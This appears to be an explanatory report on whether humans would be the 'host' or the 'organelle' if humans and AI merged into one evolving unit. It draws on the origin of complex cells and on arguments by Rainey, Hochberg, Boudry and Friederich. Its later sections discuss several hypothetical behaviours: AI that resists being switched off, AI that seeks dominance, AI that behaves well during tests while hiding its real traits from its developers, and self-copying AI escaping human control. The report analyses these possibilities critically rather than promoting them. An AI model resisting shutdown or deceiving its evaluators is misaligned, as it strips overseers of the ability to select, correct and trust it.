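# Host or Organelle: The Role of Humans in a Merged Human-AI System

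## How two microbes became one cell, and what is being asked about humans and AI

All animals, plants and fungi are made of complex cells, which began roughly two billion years ago as a merger of two microbes. One microbe's lineage gave rise to the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the cell's genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's usable energy. Some evolutionary biologists now ask whether humans and artificial intelligence (AI) could similarly merge into one evolving unit and, if so, which would play the mitochondrion's role.

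Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, raised the question in a 2025 paper. The institute's press release about the paper, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), summarizes their idea that humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. The comparison depends heavily on what happened to the two microbes, and biologists know some parts of that history much better than others.

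### The merger

Bacteria and archaea are small cells with little internal structure. Archaea look much like bacteria, but they form a separate branch of life and build their membranes from different molecules. Complex (eukaryotic) cells have a nucleus, an internal skeleton, a network of internal membranes and, with few exceptions, mitochondria.

These cells descend from a symbiosis, a lasting close association between two different kinds of organism, whether or not both benefit. One partner, the symbiont, lives in or on the other, the host. In an endosymbiosis, the symbiont lives inside the host's body or cell. On the standard account, the host was one of the Asgard archaea, the group of archaea most closely related to complex cells, and the symbiont was a bacterium from a group called the alphaproteobacteria. Over a very long time, the bacterium became an organelle, a working part of the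 cell.

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost almost all of its genes. Free-living bacteria typically have genes for thousands of proteins, whereas the most gene-rich mitochondrial DNA discovered so far has 66, according to Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*. The other genes either disappeared or moved to the nucleus. In humans, the nucleus now encodes about 99% of the mitochondrion's proteins, which the cell makes outside the mitochondrion and then imports. The mitochondrion is also more than a shrunken bacterium. When Chen and colleagues reconstructed the mitochondrial proteins of the last common ancestor of all living complex cells, alphaproteobacteria were the largest microbial source but accounted for only about 15% of the microbial contribution.

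Biologists still dispute the order of events. Some think the mitochondrion came early and set off everything else, perhaps because a larger and more elaborate cell needed the extra energy. Older theories predicted that some living complex cells would come from lineages that never had mitochondria, but nobody has found any. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, a 2026 genomic study, recounts that every candidate turned out to have lost its mitochondria later. This gives the early view only limited support, because it shows that the last common ancestor of living complex cells probably had mitochondria but doesn't show how long that ancestor's own forebears had lived without them.

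Recent dating work favours the view that the mitochondrion arrived late. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) estimated when ancient genes were duplicated. When a cell duplicates a gene by mistake, the two copies gather mutations separately, so the differences between them give a rough date for the duplication, using mutation rates calibrated partly with fossils. The team dated duplications in 135 gene families, 95 of archaeal origin and 40 of bacterial origin, all from before the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. They put the start of the merger at about 2.2 billion years ago and found that 85% of the archaeal duplications came earlier. Some of those early duplications produced genes that now serve the cell's skeleton and internal membranes, so the host already had some complex machinery when the bacterium arrived.

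Kay and colleagues make a less direct case for an early nucleus. Nuclear pores, the gateways in the nucleus's wall, have no known counterpart in living bacteria or archaea, so the team had to date proteins that work in the nucleus today and infer from their ages when the nucleus arose. They concede that the signals that steer such proteins to the nucleus might be older than the nucleus.

Chen and colleagues reached the same order by a different method, comparing the relative lengths of branches on gene family trees, and they checked that a faster or slower rate of change in the bacterial genes could not explain the result. The agreement between the two methods adds some support, but both work backwards from surviving genes, and there is no living intermediate form to check them against. Imachi, Nobu and colleagues (2026), in *Eukaryotes’ closest relatives are internally simple syntrophic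 peptidotrophic archaea*, grew two strains from the archaeal lineage nearest to complex cells and found them internally simple. If the host was already complex before the merger, it became so after its lineage split from the lineage of these archaea.

Complex cells have bacterial-type membranes, which is odd if the host was an archaeon. To explain this, some biologists propose that a bacterium first engulfed the archaeon, whose own membrane then disappeared, and that the ancestor of the mitochondrion joined in a second endosymbiosis. An earlier version of *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* describes this model as less parsimonious but able to account for the membranes. If it is right, the lineage that gave rise to the nucleus began as a symbiont rather than a host, so even in the textbook case a partner's starting role would not determine what it ended up controlling.

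None of these disputes is about the outcome. The archaeal lineage gave rise to the nucleus, the bacterium became the mitochondrion, and the two now reproduce as one cell.

### Individuals, and how new ones arise

Natural selection can act on a merged system as a whole only if such systems vary, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them (heredity). Anything that meets all three conditions is an evolutionary individual, whatever its size and however many organisms it contains.

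Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, uses the honeybee colony as an example. Colonies differ from one another and produce offspring colonies, which resemble their parents because each colony's bees come from a single queen's line. Colonies that do well therefore leave more colonies like themselves, so selection shapes colonies as well as individual bees.

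Individuals can sit inside other individuals, an arrangement Rainey compares to Russian dolls. A bee colony contains bees, the bees contain cells, and the cells contain mitochondria that still carry remnants of bacterial DNA. Selection can act at each of these levels, and not always in the same direction. In a cancer, for example, a line of cells multiplies without restraint and for a while outcompetes its neighbours, but it harms the body they all depend on.

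Many organised, competitive things fail the test for being an evolutionary individual. Human societies vary, and one may expand until it replaces another, but a society does not leave daughter societies that resemble it in the way that a hive does. Rainey compares this to grey squirrels, which have replaced red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom but are not descended from them. Companies also differ and compete, but Rainey (2026) points out in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. So a thing can spread, last for centuries and reshape its surroundings without being an evolutionary individual, and much of the argument about humans and AI depends on this point.

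In a transition in individuality, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new, larger evolutionary individual and from then on reproduce only as part of it. Rainey and Hochberg list the usual examples in the opening of their paper, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in the blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Independent genes formed chromosomes, single cells formed many-celled bodies, solitary insects formed colonies, and two microbes formed the complex cell.

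Biologists also use "major transition" in a looser sense that includes any new way of storing and passing on information. Human language might qualify, because it changed what one generation can pass to the next. But people who share a language still reproduce separately, so language alone did not make them one individual.

In a transition in individuality, it matters a great deal whether the partners are relatives. Biologists call the transition fraternal when they are, as when single cells formed multicellular bodies. Heredity is easy in this case, because a body's cells descend from one another and carry almost identical genes, so a new body that grows from one of them will resemble the old one. The difficult step is for a clump of cells to acquire a way of reproducing as a clump.

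The complex cell formed from an archaeon and a bacterium that could each already reproduce. The difficulty was getting them to reproduce together. If partners separate at every generation and pair with whatever stranger is nearest, a pairing that works well can't produce more pairings like itself, so selection on pairs achieves very little. Once one microbe lived inside the other, the two passed into the next generation together. A transition that joins partners of separate ancestry is called egalitarian, which is misleading because the partners need not be equal afterwards. The mitochondrion, for example, kept almost none of its genes.

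A union of humans and AI would join unlike partners, so the complex cell, which formed from two different microbes, is a better precedent than the body or the beehive. The precedent is imperfect, because humans make AI, whereas the archaeon did not make the bacterium it merged with. All of this remains conjecture. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) call the whole domain "still largely speculative" in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces a collection of papers that apply these ideas to humans and ends with a sceptic's contribution.

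### How an AI model comes to exist and multiply

The comparison requires some idea of what reproduction could mean for software. A modern AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on enormous quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to improve its outputs. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on a great deal of specialised hardware. The finished weights are stored in a file that a computer can copy exactly.

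Developers often continue with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts the model to a task or a manner of responding. Fine-tuning a copy produces a variant and leaves the original unchanged. Deployment means putting the model to use, usually on servers in data centres. Each running copy is an instance, and a popular model may run as many instances at once, all with the same weights. Shutting down an instance does not destroy the model as long as someone keeps a file of its weights. Conversations do not normally change the weights unless the developer later trains on records of them.

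A model can multiply in two ways. More instances can run from the same weights, which adds copies but no variety. Or developers can build a successor, which differs from the original but inherits some of its training data and methods, and sometimes its weights. Neither closely resembles animal reproduction. Rainey's 2026 paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, likens the updating of language models to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, since improvements picked up in use can go into the next version. It describes such models as persisting without reproducing independently.

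The kind of AI also matters. Rainey's 2023 paper is mostly about personal devices, whose software adapts to one owner and could pass to that owner's child. It is much harder to say who the human partner would be for a chatbot that serves millions of people from one set of weights.

### What "host or organelle?" can mean

In this report, a composite is a human or group of humans together with the AI systems they are coupled to. Biologists define a host as the partner that houses the other, but this definition is little help in classifying a composite's parts. A phone sits in a pocket and a language model runs in a data centre, so neither side lives inside the other as a mitochondrion lives inside a cell. People who argue about which side would be the host must therefore mean something else by "host", and they do not all mean the same thing.

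People who ask whether humans would be the host or the organelle may be asking which partner's reproduction produces new copies of the whole system. When a complex cell divides, its mitochondria pass into the daughter cells, and they have no other way to reach the next generation. In a merged human-AI system, the question is whether new human-AI pairings arise because people have children and equip them with AI, or because AI systems spread to new places and take on new people there.

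They may be asking who directs the combined system. In the cell, the nucleus has the larger role in this, since it holds the instructions for nearly everything the mitochondrion contains. Between humans and AI, directing would mean deciding what the other side does, what it learns and whether it continues.

Or they may be asking which partner cannot leave. Biologists call dependence obligate when one partner can no longer survive or reproduce without the other. Mitochondria depend on their host cells in this way, but nearly all complex cells also depend on their mitochondria. Chen and colleagues mention a rare exception, the free-living species *Monocercomonoides exilis*, which appears to have lost its mitochondria entirely. So even in the standard example, being unable to leave does not distinguish host from organelle. In the case of humans and AI, Rainey observes that AI devices depend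 fully on people from the start, while people do not yet depend fully on the devices.

In the cell, the same partner handles both reproduction and direction, so the word "host" covers both roles. In a human-AI composite, different partners could fill them. In the press release's picture, humans provide reproduction and energy, while AI is the informational hub. Humans are then the host if the word refers to reproduction and the organelle if it refers to direction, so two people could fully accept this picture and still disagree about which one humans are.

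People give three answers to whether humans would be the host or the organelle in a merged system. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) and similar accounts of Rainey and Hochberg's argument describe AI as coordinating a larger entity in which people are components, which would make humans the dependent part. Others answer that humans are the host, because people decide which AI systems to train, copy and switch off. A third answer is that neither word fits, because no human-AI pair yet reproduces as a pair.

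## The argument that humans would become the dependent part

The case that humans would become the dependent part comes mainly from Rainey and Hochberg's 2025 paper and Rainey's 2026 solo paper. Roughly, the argument is that people and AI come to rely on each other more and more until natural selection starts to act on them as one unit. The parts of such a unit lose autonomy, as they have in every earlier transition of this kind, and control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate the rest. That part could be AI, and having invented it would not exempt humans from losing control.

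According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), a press release about Rainey's 2026 paper, he uses evolutionary theory to clarify how people could recognise such a transition. He isn't forecasting one. The argument is a series of conditional steps, some much stronger than others.

### How humans and AI would come to depend on each other

Rainey and Hochberg point out that the archaeon and the bacterium probably began with a loose, opportunistic and possibly hostile relationship, and became interdependent only later. On this view, most people's current ability to do without AI is weak evidence about how the relationship between humans and AI will develop.

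In the opening paragraphs that Bownds reproduces, they describe an AI much bigger than a personal assistant, a system spread across the world's societies that works as one but does not copy itself. Nobody would have to design the whole system, because competition and economic pressure could be enough to spread it. In their account, it would learn from people while advising them and mediating between them, and it would probably modify its own code in response to feedback.

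The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology lists as early signs AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, along with a growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. Even if all of this is true and increasing, it is only dependence, which doesn't create a new evolutionary individual. People have depended on farming for thousands of years, but they and their crops still reproduce separately.

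### How selection could come to act on both together

Dependent partners become a unit of selection only if they also reproduce together. Cell division carried both microbes into the next generation, but humans and AI share nothing like it. Rainey therefore looks for what biologists call a scaffold, an outside condition or rule that would make humans and AI reproduce as a unit before they can do so unaided.

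Rainey illustrates the idea with bacteria in a pond. The bacteria need oxygen from the surface, and they can stay there only by clinging to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and collapses. Cells from a surviving mat then drift over and colonise the empty reed. The mats cannot reproduce on their own, but the gaps between the reeds keep them separate, and each new mat resembles the old one because it grows from one of the old mat's cells. Mats whose cells make more glue last longer and colonise more reeds, even if those cells divide more slowly. The reeds have made mats into units of selection, and over time the mats could evolve a life cycle that no longer needs the reeds.

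In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes three routes that might do something similar for humans and AI: AI that persists without reproducing, AI lineages that copy themselves, and AI that children inherit from their parents.

If people communicate and make decisions through persistent AI, the kind closest to today's language models, their evolutionary success may come to depend on how well they fit in with it. Only the humans would reproduce, though, and Rainey concludes that this route stays largely outside full evolutionary individuality. He mentions a borderline case that would come closer, in which institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

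This is a problem for the 2025 paper, because the global AI that Rainey and Hochberg describe there is the persistent kind. By Rainey's later account, such an AI would create conditions that favour a transition but would not complete one.

Merging with AI systems that copied themselves with variations would be closer to the original merger. These systems would form their own lineages, and humans could partner with them much as the archaeon did with the bacterium. But the partners' interests might diverge. In a magazine viewpoint, Rainey (2023) warned that self-replicating AI would evolve by natural selection and could spread rapidly beyond human control. A stable partnership would need a way to enforce cooperation, such as penalties for cheating or the freedom to switch partners. If it worked, Rainey expects it to resemble a biological mutualism, in which both partners benefit and each keeps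 some autonomy. So replicating AI wouldn't necessarily turn humans into anything like an organelle.

Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for a transition, and it is the route he has worked out in most detail.

### An AI that children inherit

In his 2023 paper, Rainey proposes that the law require everyone to have an AI device, and that when someone has a child, the contents of the parent's device go onto a new device for the child. He argues that this rule would be enough to make humans and their devices units of selection, without anyone putting anything into human DNA.

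Humans already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The devices vary too, since each adapts to its owner, but they don't reproduce. Copying them under the rule gives them a form of reproduction, timed to human births. Suppose a parent has an inherited tendency to diabetes and an AI that has become very good at managing that parent's diet. The child may receive both. If people with that combination have more surviving children than others, the combination will spread, and selection will have acted on the human and the AI as a pair.

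Rainey notes that something like this already happens, because parents hand down old phones with their apps and share subscriptions with their children. But a child can also replace the parent's AI, in which case the pair passes on much less than the rule assumes.

Rainey thinks this route is far more plausible than one in which groups of humans fuse into something like a beehive. A government could in principle assign people to groups, forbid them to have children outside the group and split the successful groups in two. But individuals would gain by breaking these rules, so somebody would have to enforce them forever. He expects the AI rule, by contrast, to become unnecessary eventually, because selection on the pairs would make humans and their AI increasingly dependent on each other.

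It would still have to start as a law, and Rainey worries about who would write it. A state or a religious movement could slip its own aims into the algorithms that every child receives. He also asks whether a child should inherit AI from one parent or both. If both parents passed on mitochondria, he argues, the two sets would probably come into conflict, and harmful mutations could spread unchecked. By analogy, he thinks AI inherited from a single parent would probably work best.

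An obvious objection is that the argument applies equally well to hammers. Parents can hand down hammers, hammers affect how well people do, and their design changes over generations. Rainey accepts most of this comparison but answers that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas AI learns from its owner and reacts in real time, so dependence could develop much faster. That is a good reason to expect AI to become more entangled with people than hammers are, but it doesn't make AI any more heritable than a hammer, so the argument still depends on the copying rule.

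### The experiment with red and green bacteria

Rainey cites an experiment to show that an outside rule can make a mixed community evolve as a unit. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell took two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they made a red or a green fluorescent protein. They put an equal mix of the two, which looks yellow, into each of 60 wells of rich growth medium on a plastic plate.

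Every 48 hours the researchers chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each sample into a fresh well, which brought the number back to 60. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or 70 days. In one version they chose the 30 communities closest to an even mix, and in the control they chose 30 at random.

When the experimenters chose at random, green cells took over every community because they grow faster. Even a modest advantage would be enough. If green gained 20% on red in each cycle (a made-up figure), the ratio of green to red would grow almost 600-fold over 35 cycles, and a sample of 100 cells would probably contain no red ones. When the experimenters selected for an even mix, the communities stayed yellow.

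The resemblance between parent and offspring communities was weak because it came only from the sampling. A hundred cells from an evenly mixed well will usually include between 40 and 60 red ones, so a new community starts out roughly like its parent. Chance and green's faster growth then make it less similar. In Rainey's example of how the resemblance could improve, only one offspring community in ten closely resembles its parent until a mutant red cell appears whose interaction with green cells raises the figure to one in two. Communities with the mutant would quickly replace the others, and the two strains would have taken a step towards reproducing together.

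The experimenters did not observe that step. Rainey's support for it comes from mathematical models in which two kinds of cell evolve to affect each other's growth in ways that correct a lopsided starting mix. In these models, communities keep resembling their parents even after the modellers remove the outside selection. The experiments with bacteria show only that selection between communities can overcome an advantage within them while somebody outside enforces that selection.

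The experiment differs greatly from the case of humans and AI. Both strains could already copy themselves, which a personal AI device can't do. The experimenters eliminated half of all communities every two days on a single criterion, and human societies have nothing comparable. Rainey expects selection on human-AI pairs to produce dependence "rapidly", but 35 human generations would take almost 900 years at 25 years each, and few AI systems are likely to stay recognisable for that long. People may well come to depend on AI much sooner by changing their habits, which doesn't require selection on pairs.

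The experiment also gives no evidence about which partner would be in charge. The experimenters rewarded an even mix, and neither strain directed the other.

### Firms whose AI could be copied

If the composite were a company, selection could act on it without waiting for new human generations. In his 2026 paper, Rainey suggests that AI could give firms the ability to reproduce, which they currently lack. A firm's routines, knowledge, and methods of training and decision-making are now spread across its staff and many documents. If the firm encoded all of this in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would hire new people and run a second firm much like the first.

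Franchise chains already do a weaker version of this with their operating manuals, but a manual leaves a lot to the manager. An AI system that assigns the work and makes the decisions would leave much less, so the new firm would resemble its parent more closely. Firms would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, and competition would favour those best at producing firms like themselves. Rainey thinks these firms would probably hire, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines and decisions.

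Copying an AI system takes far less time than raising a child, so many generations of firms could fit into one human lifetime. The copies could also be nearly exact, which would avoid much of the difficulty the bacterial communities had with heredity. Selection could therefore act fastest through firms.

Rainey offers the idea as a mechanism and does not point to any firm that works this way. It also involves a different kind of selection on people. A firm that keeps only compliant staff changes who works there, but not which humans are born or what they inherit, and people who leave can work somewhere else. The evolving unit would be the AI together with its current staff, and it would draw on the human species from outside.

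### Why humans might lose control, and why having made AI wouldn't help

Rainey argues that if one of these routes succeeds and selection acts on composites, the parts would lose autonomy, because this has happened in every known transition. Genes in a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently. Most cells in an animal's body cannot found a new animal, a role left to the germline, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. This happens because parts that multiply at the whole's expense damage it, as cancer does, so wholes that restrain their parts leave more offspring. The loss of autonomy is probably the best-supported step in the argument, but it applies only after composites have begun to reproduce as units.

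Hochberg thinks a loss of autonomy need not be a threat. In the institute's press release, he observes that life's earlier transitions also took autonomy away from the parts and produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. Rainey and Hochberg similarly write that such a shift need not be undesirable. But a whole can become more stable while its parts become worse off, and people, unlike bacteria, would care if that happened to them.

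Losing autonomy would not by itself make humans subordinate, since AI would lose autonomy too. Rainey therefore needs a further claim about control. The archaeon and the bacterium did not share control equally, and he infers that control in a human-AI composite would go to the part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. This part "need not be the biological one", he writes, and humans could end up essential but subordinate. He claims only that this is possible and does not estimate how likely it is. His main precedent for unequal control between unrelated partners is a single merger.

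In the 2025 paper, AI is expected to be the coordinator because it would handle people's memory and decisions. Edward Ruoyang Shi, a linguist who has written a response to that paper, doubts that reliance leads so easily to control, and treats the two as separate questions in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026). A driver may be unable to manage without a navigation system, but the system remains an external aid, and the driver still chooses the destination. Shi proposes five levels of integration, ranging from the occasional use of a tool to a shared system of memory that both sides can revise and that answers to human goals. He thinks AI that supports a person's thinking is common today, while stable, reciprocal routines between people and AI are emerging. Nobody has yet demonstrated the highest level.

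Shi presents his article as a supplement to Rainey and Hochberg and does not dispute their main claim. He accepts that something can be an evolutionary individual without having a unified mind. A nucleus regulates its cell without thinking, and AI could likewise regulate a composite without forming a shared mind with the people in it. The discussion is still at an early stage. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, a workshop in Plön will take up the topic in November 2026.

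The last step of the argument is that having made AI would not protect humans from becoming the dependent part. The complex cell is an imperfect analogy here, as Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge, because neither microbe made the other. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces the new component itself, and he looks for cases in which such a product later evolved independently. Most such products never do. Duplicated genes stay part of the organism, and tools and language still depend on the people who use them.

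Transmissible cancers are the exception. They begin as an animal's own cells, escape its controls and spread between animals as independent lineages, as has happened in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish such as clams. They show that a lineage can produce something that evolves against the lineage's interests. In experiments with microbes, by contrast, mutant cells that exploited a simple group ended up helping the group to propagate. In neither case did the product take control of the lineage that made it, so these examples support only part of Rainey's argument.

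Rainey's general point still seems right, because selection acts on what the parts of a composite do now, regardless of where they came from. However, people are still training the models, running the data centres and deciding which versions to keep. Continuing to produce AI might protect humans even though having invented it wouldn't, and Rainey's argument about origins doesn't address that possibility.

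### Does the complex cell put humans in the mitochondrion's place?

Rainey and Hochberg give coordination to AI, and energy supply and reproduction to humans. Humans therefore only partly match the mitochondrion, which supplies the complex cell's energy, because the nucleus's lineage handles both coordination and reproduction there.

| Role | Complex cell | Global, persistent AI | AI that children inherit | Firms with copyable AI |
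|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating the whole | Nucleus | AI | Open: AI or human | AI |
| Producing new wholes | Cell division, which the nucleus directs | Humans, by having children | Humans, by having children | Copying the AI and hiring staff |
| How the other partner gets there | Mitochondria pass into the daughter cells | AI is already there | AI is copied to the child's device | New people join |

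Even the energy comparison is loose. Mitochondria release energy from food for the cell to use, whereas people supply energy to AI only in the sense that they build and run the power stations that provide data centres with electricity.

If AI were inherited, the roles would come close to reversing, with AI as the organelle and humans as the host. A personal AI would reach the next generation only when its owner had a child, much as a mitochondrion reaches a new cell only when the old one divides. Rainey himself uses mitochondria as the model for how AI should pass from parent to child. Selection would also work against any AI that left its owners with fewer children, so the AI's evolutionary success would depend on theirs.

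That would give humans less security than it seems to. Cows give birth to every calf in a herd, but the farmer decides which cows breed. Humans could likewise do all the reproducing while something else decided who had children and with what support. Rainey's borderline case, in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI, would be one such arrangement. So Rainey and Hochberg could still be right that humans would be subordinate. But they would need to show that AI would control human reproduction, and the analogy with the cell gives no reason to expect that.

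Firms with copyable AI fit the analogy better, because the AI would hold the information and people would copy it to make a new firm. But the staff would still differ from mitochondria, which pass from a cell to its daughter cells and cannot live outside a cell. Each generation of staff would join from outside the firm, and their children might never work there.

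## The argument that humans are the host

The argument is that humans look much more like a host than an organelle because they can have children without AI, AI multiplies only when people copy it, and people choose which AI systems to copy. Different writers have made parts of this argument, mostly while addressing other questions. Rainey makes one part while arguing that a merger is possible, and a group of biologists makes another in an essay on brain implants and human evolution. Two philosophers make the most developed part in a paper about whether AI will become selfish.

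### Birth and copying

People would go on having children if every AI system stopped working tomorrow, but AI would soon stop running if people stopped maintaining computers. Rainey accepts that personal devices depend on people in this way, and he expects people to become dependent on the devices too. That would be a different kind of dependence, because a person who couldn't cope without AI would still have a body that can produce a child, whereas nothing in a personal device can produce another device.

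People get some of their microbiome, the community of microbes they carry, from their mothers at birth and some from elsewhere later on. Rainey argues that if babies got all their microbes from their mothers, humans and their microbes would evolve as a unit. Some insects already evolve this way with bacteria that live inside them and pass from parent to offspring. The insect is the host because it houses the bacteria and its reproduction carries them into the next generation. Under Rainey's inheritance rule, a child's AI would be passed on in much the same way, which would make the human the host.

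No country has such a rule, and today's AI isn't passed on when people have children. A company copies a model onto more servers when demand rises, whether or not any of its users has a child. People control both their own reproduction and the copying of models, which is good evidence that they are currently the senior partner. But humans and AI don't share a single process of reproduction, as the insect and its bacteria do.

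The present arrangement might also change. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey warns that people could overlook a future component of a new individual because it first appears as a subordinate product or tool. The warning is fair, but the possibility that a subordinate part could later merge is no reason to expect it to end up in charge.

### Taking AI into the body

The word "host" fits most literally when a person has a device inside their skull. A brain-computer interface carries signals from the brain to a computer, or the other way. Surgeons implant some of these devices, while others sit on the scalp. Zybailov, Kosovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence*, compare such interfaces to endosymbiosis. They describe mitochondria, and the chloroplasts that capture sunlight in plant cells, as a kind of biological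 "technology" that host cells took in and that let them do more. By this comparison, a person who took in an AI-driven implant would resemble the host cell.

Their examples are medical. Interfaces have restored movement to paralysed people, helped patients with locked-in syndrome (who are conscious but almost completely paralysed) to communicate, and let users move robotic limbs or computer cursors by brain activity alone. AI could interpret the large amounts of neural data involved. Zybailov and colleagues also imagine AI-enhanced humans guiding the emergence of autonomous AI agents with their own goals, so people would lead, at least at first. They do not say outright that the human is the host, but their comparison hardly allows another reading, since the human body houses the device and the device extends what the body can do.

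The comparison fails at reproduction, because the child of someone with a brain implant is born without one, and each generation would need new surgery. A pacemaker can keep its wearer alive for years without becoming part of anything that evolves. Zybailov and colleagues, who compiled their wide-ranging essay partly with ChatGPT's help, propose no way for implants to become heritable.

Their list of acquired technologies also includes the nucleus, which they describe as the cell's control centre. Besides the standard account of its origin, they mention theories in which a host cell engulfed a virus-like organism that became the nucleus. If one of these theories is right, a host doesn't necessarily control the parts it houses, and a person could likewise house an implant that ended up making the decisions.

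Zybailov and colleagues suggest that people might domesticate some AI systems and enter endosymbiosis with others, depending on how quickly AI becomes autonomous and develops something like a survival instinct. Far more of today's AI is domesticated than implanted, because domestication requires only that people control how AI multiplies.

### Selection with a breeder

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the fullest version of the domestication argument in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection will make AI selfish. Hendrycks reasons that natural selection usually produces creatures that put their own survival first, and that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. AI models differ, some do better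 than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but the conditions don't specify where the variants come from or who decides which of them reproduce. Dogs in a kennel meet them as fully as wolves in a pack, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if selection is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight chooses which variants reproduce, and his definition doesn't require that.

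To make the point more exact, Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who rates evolving populations on several scales by how closely they match textbook natural selection. AI is a poor match on some of them. AI developers borrow methods from one another, so the lines of descent are tangled instead of running from parents to offspring. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, while textbook variation comes mostly in small steps. The most important difference is that people with some understanding of AI guide both the variation and the selection. Boudry and Friederich think that guiding the selection matters more, because even if the variation is random, the population will change in whatever direction the selectors want.

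They argue that if AI systems reproduced without human control and nobody steered the selection, the systems could well evolve to be self-serving through many generations of competition for survival and for resources such as computing time. They agree with Hendrycks that the winners might seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off.

Domestication removes both conditions. Biologists most often judge whether a species is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates, and animals that escape and breed on their own again have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich considered AI still domesticated when they wrote, because people decided which systems to develop, release or abandon. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not producing its successor by competing in the wild against slightly different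 copies of itself. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have since drawn a similar line between breeder scenarios, in which humans choose the variants and control their copying, and ecosystem scenarios, in which variants spread without human choice. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that ecosystem scenarios are further off than the three researchers suggest.

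A breeder can also want something dangerous. Some people have bred dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Such systems would still be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people would fully control their reproduction. The argument is therefore about who is in charge, which may not be humanity as a whole. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes tamed AI as serving humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine". Most people don't breed AI themselves, but influence it as customers by choosing among the products that a few companies offer.

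### How the breeder could lose control

Competition could leave the breeders without a choice. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whatever AI helps them beat their rivals, even if it is deceptive or power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because regulators and customers demanded safety and accidents were expensive. For example, the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and led to costly legal settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

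They acknowledge that AI is a harder case. It has far more uses than a nuclear reactor, so regulators will struggle to list in advance every way it might fail, and even its makers can't fully explain how it works. But they point out that breeders improved plants and animals for a long time without knowing what DNA was, although some potato varieties unexpectedly turned out to be poisonous.

The potatoes also show the limit of this reply. Breeders can select only for traits they can detect, and people soon notice a potato that makes them ill. But an AI that understood how people were judging it could behave well during tests and hide whatever would count against it. Boudry and Friederich respond that such an AI must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to explain. For natural selection to have made it selfish, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish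 than the last without developers noticing and correcting it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks but a weaker defence of human control, because an AI that came to deceive its developers for some other reason would still undermine their ability to select, and Boudry and Friederich don't rule that out.

The same gap appears when they discuss AI that goes feral. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, blind selection could take over. But they add that a sufficiently intelligent AI might well plan its own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. That supports their claim that AI needn't become selfish, but the case for humans as the host also needs people to keep control of AI's reproduction, and here AI would have become its own breeder.

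### Who sets the goals

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gave people much the same job as a breeder, who sets criteria and judges results. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the outcomes, while computers did the routine work in between. He based this partly on a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. He once spent several hours making six sets of measurements comparable and then only a few seconds comparing them. He conceded that he was the only subject and might not be typical.

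Licklider expected the arrangement to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. He guessed that the partnership might be useful for 15 years before then, though he said it could be 10 or 500. He also described systems in which the human operators mostly did what nobody had managed to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". He refused to call these systems symbiotic. The operators sound rather like the compliant staff in Rainey's imagined firms, and by Licklider's account some large computer systems already had such operators by 1960.

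Some people would already call the computer the host. Gupta (2021) reports this view in *Modern Machine and Deep Learning Systems* and rejects it because someone using a messaging app, for example, doesn't benefit the app, so the relationship isn't symbiotic. That reason is weak, since a tapeworm doesn't benefit its host either. A stronger reason is that the app doesn't house its users, carry them into the next generation or choose which of them have children.

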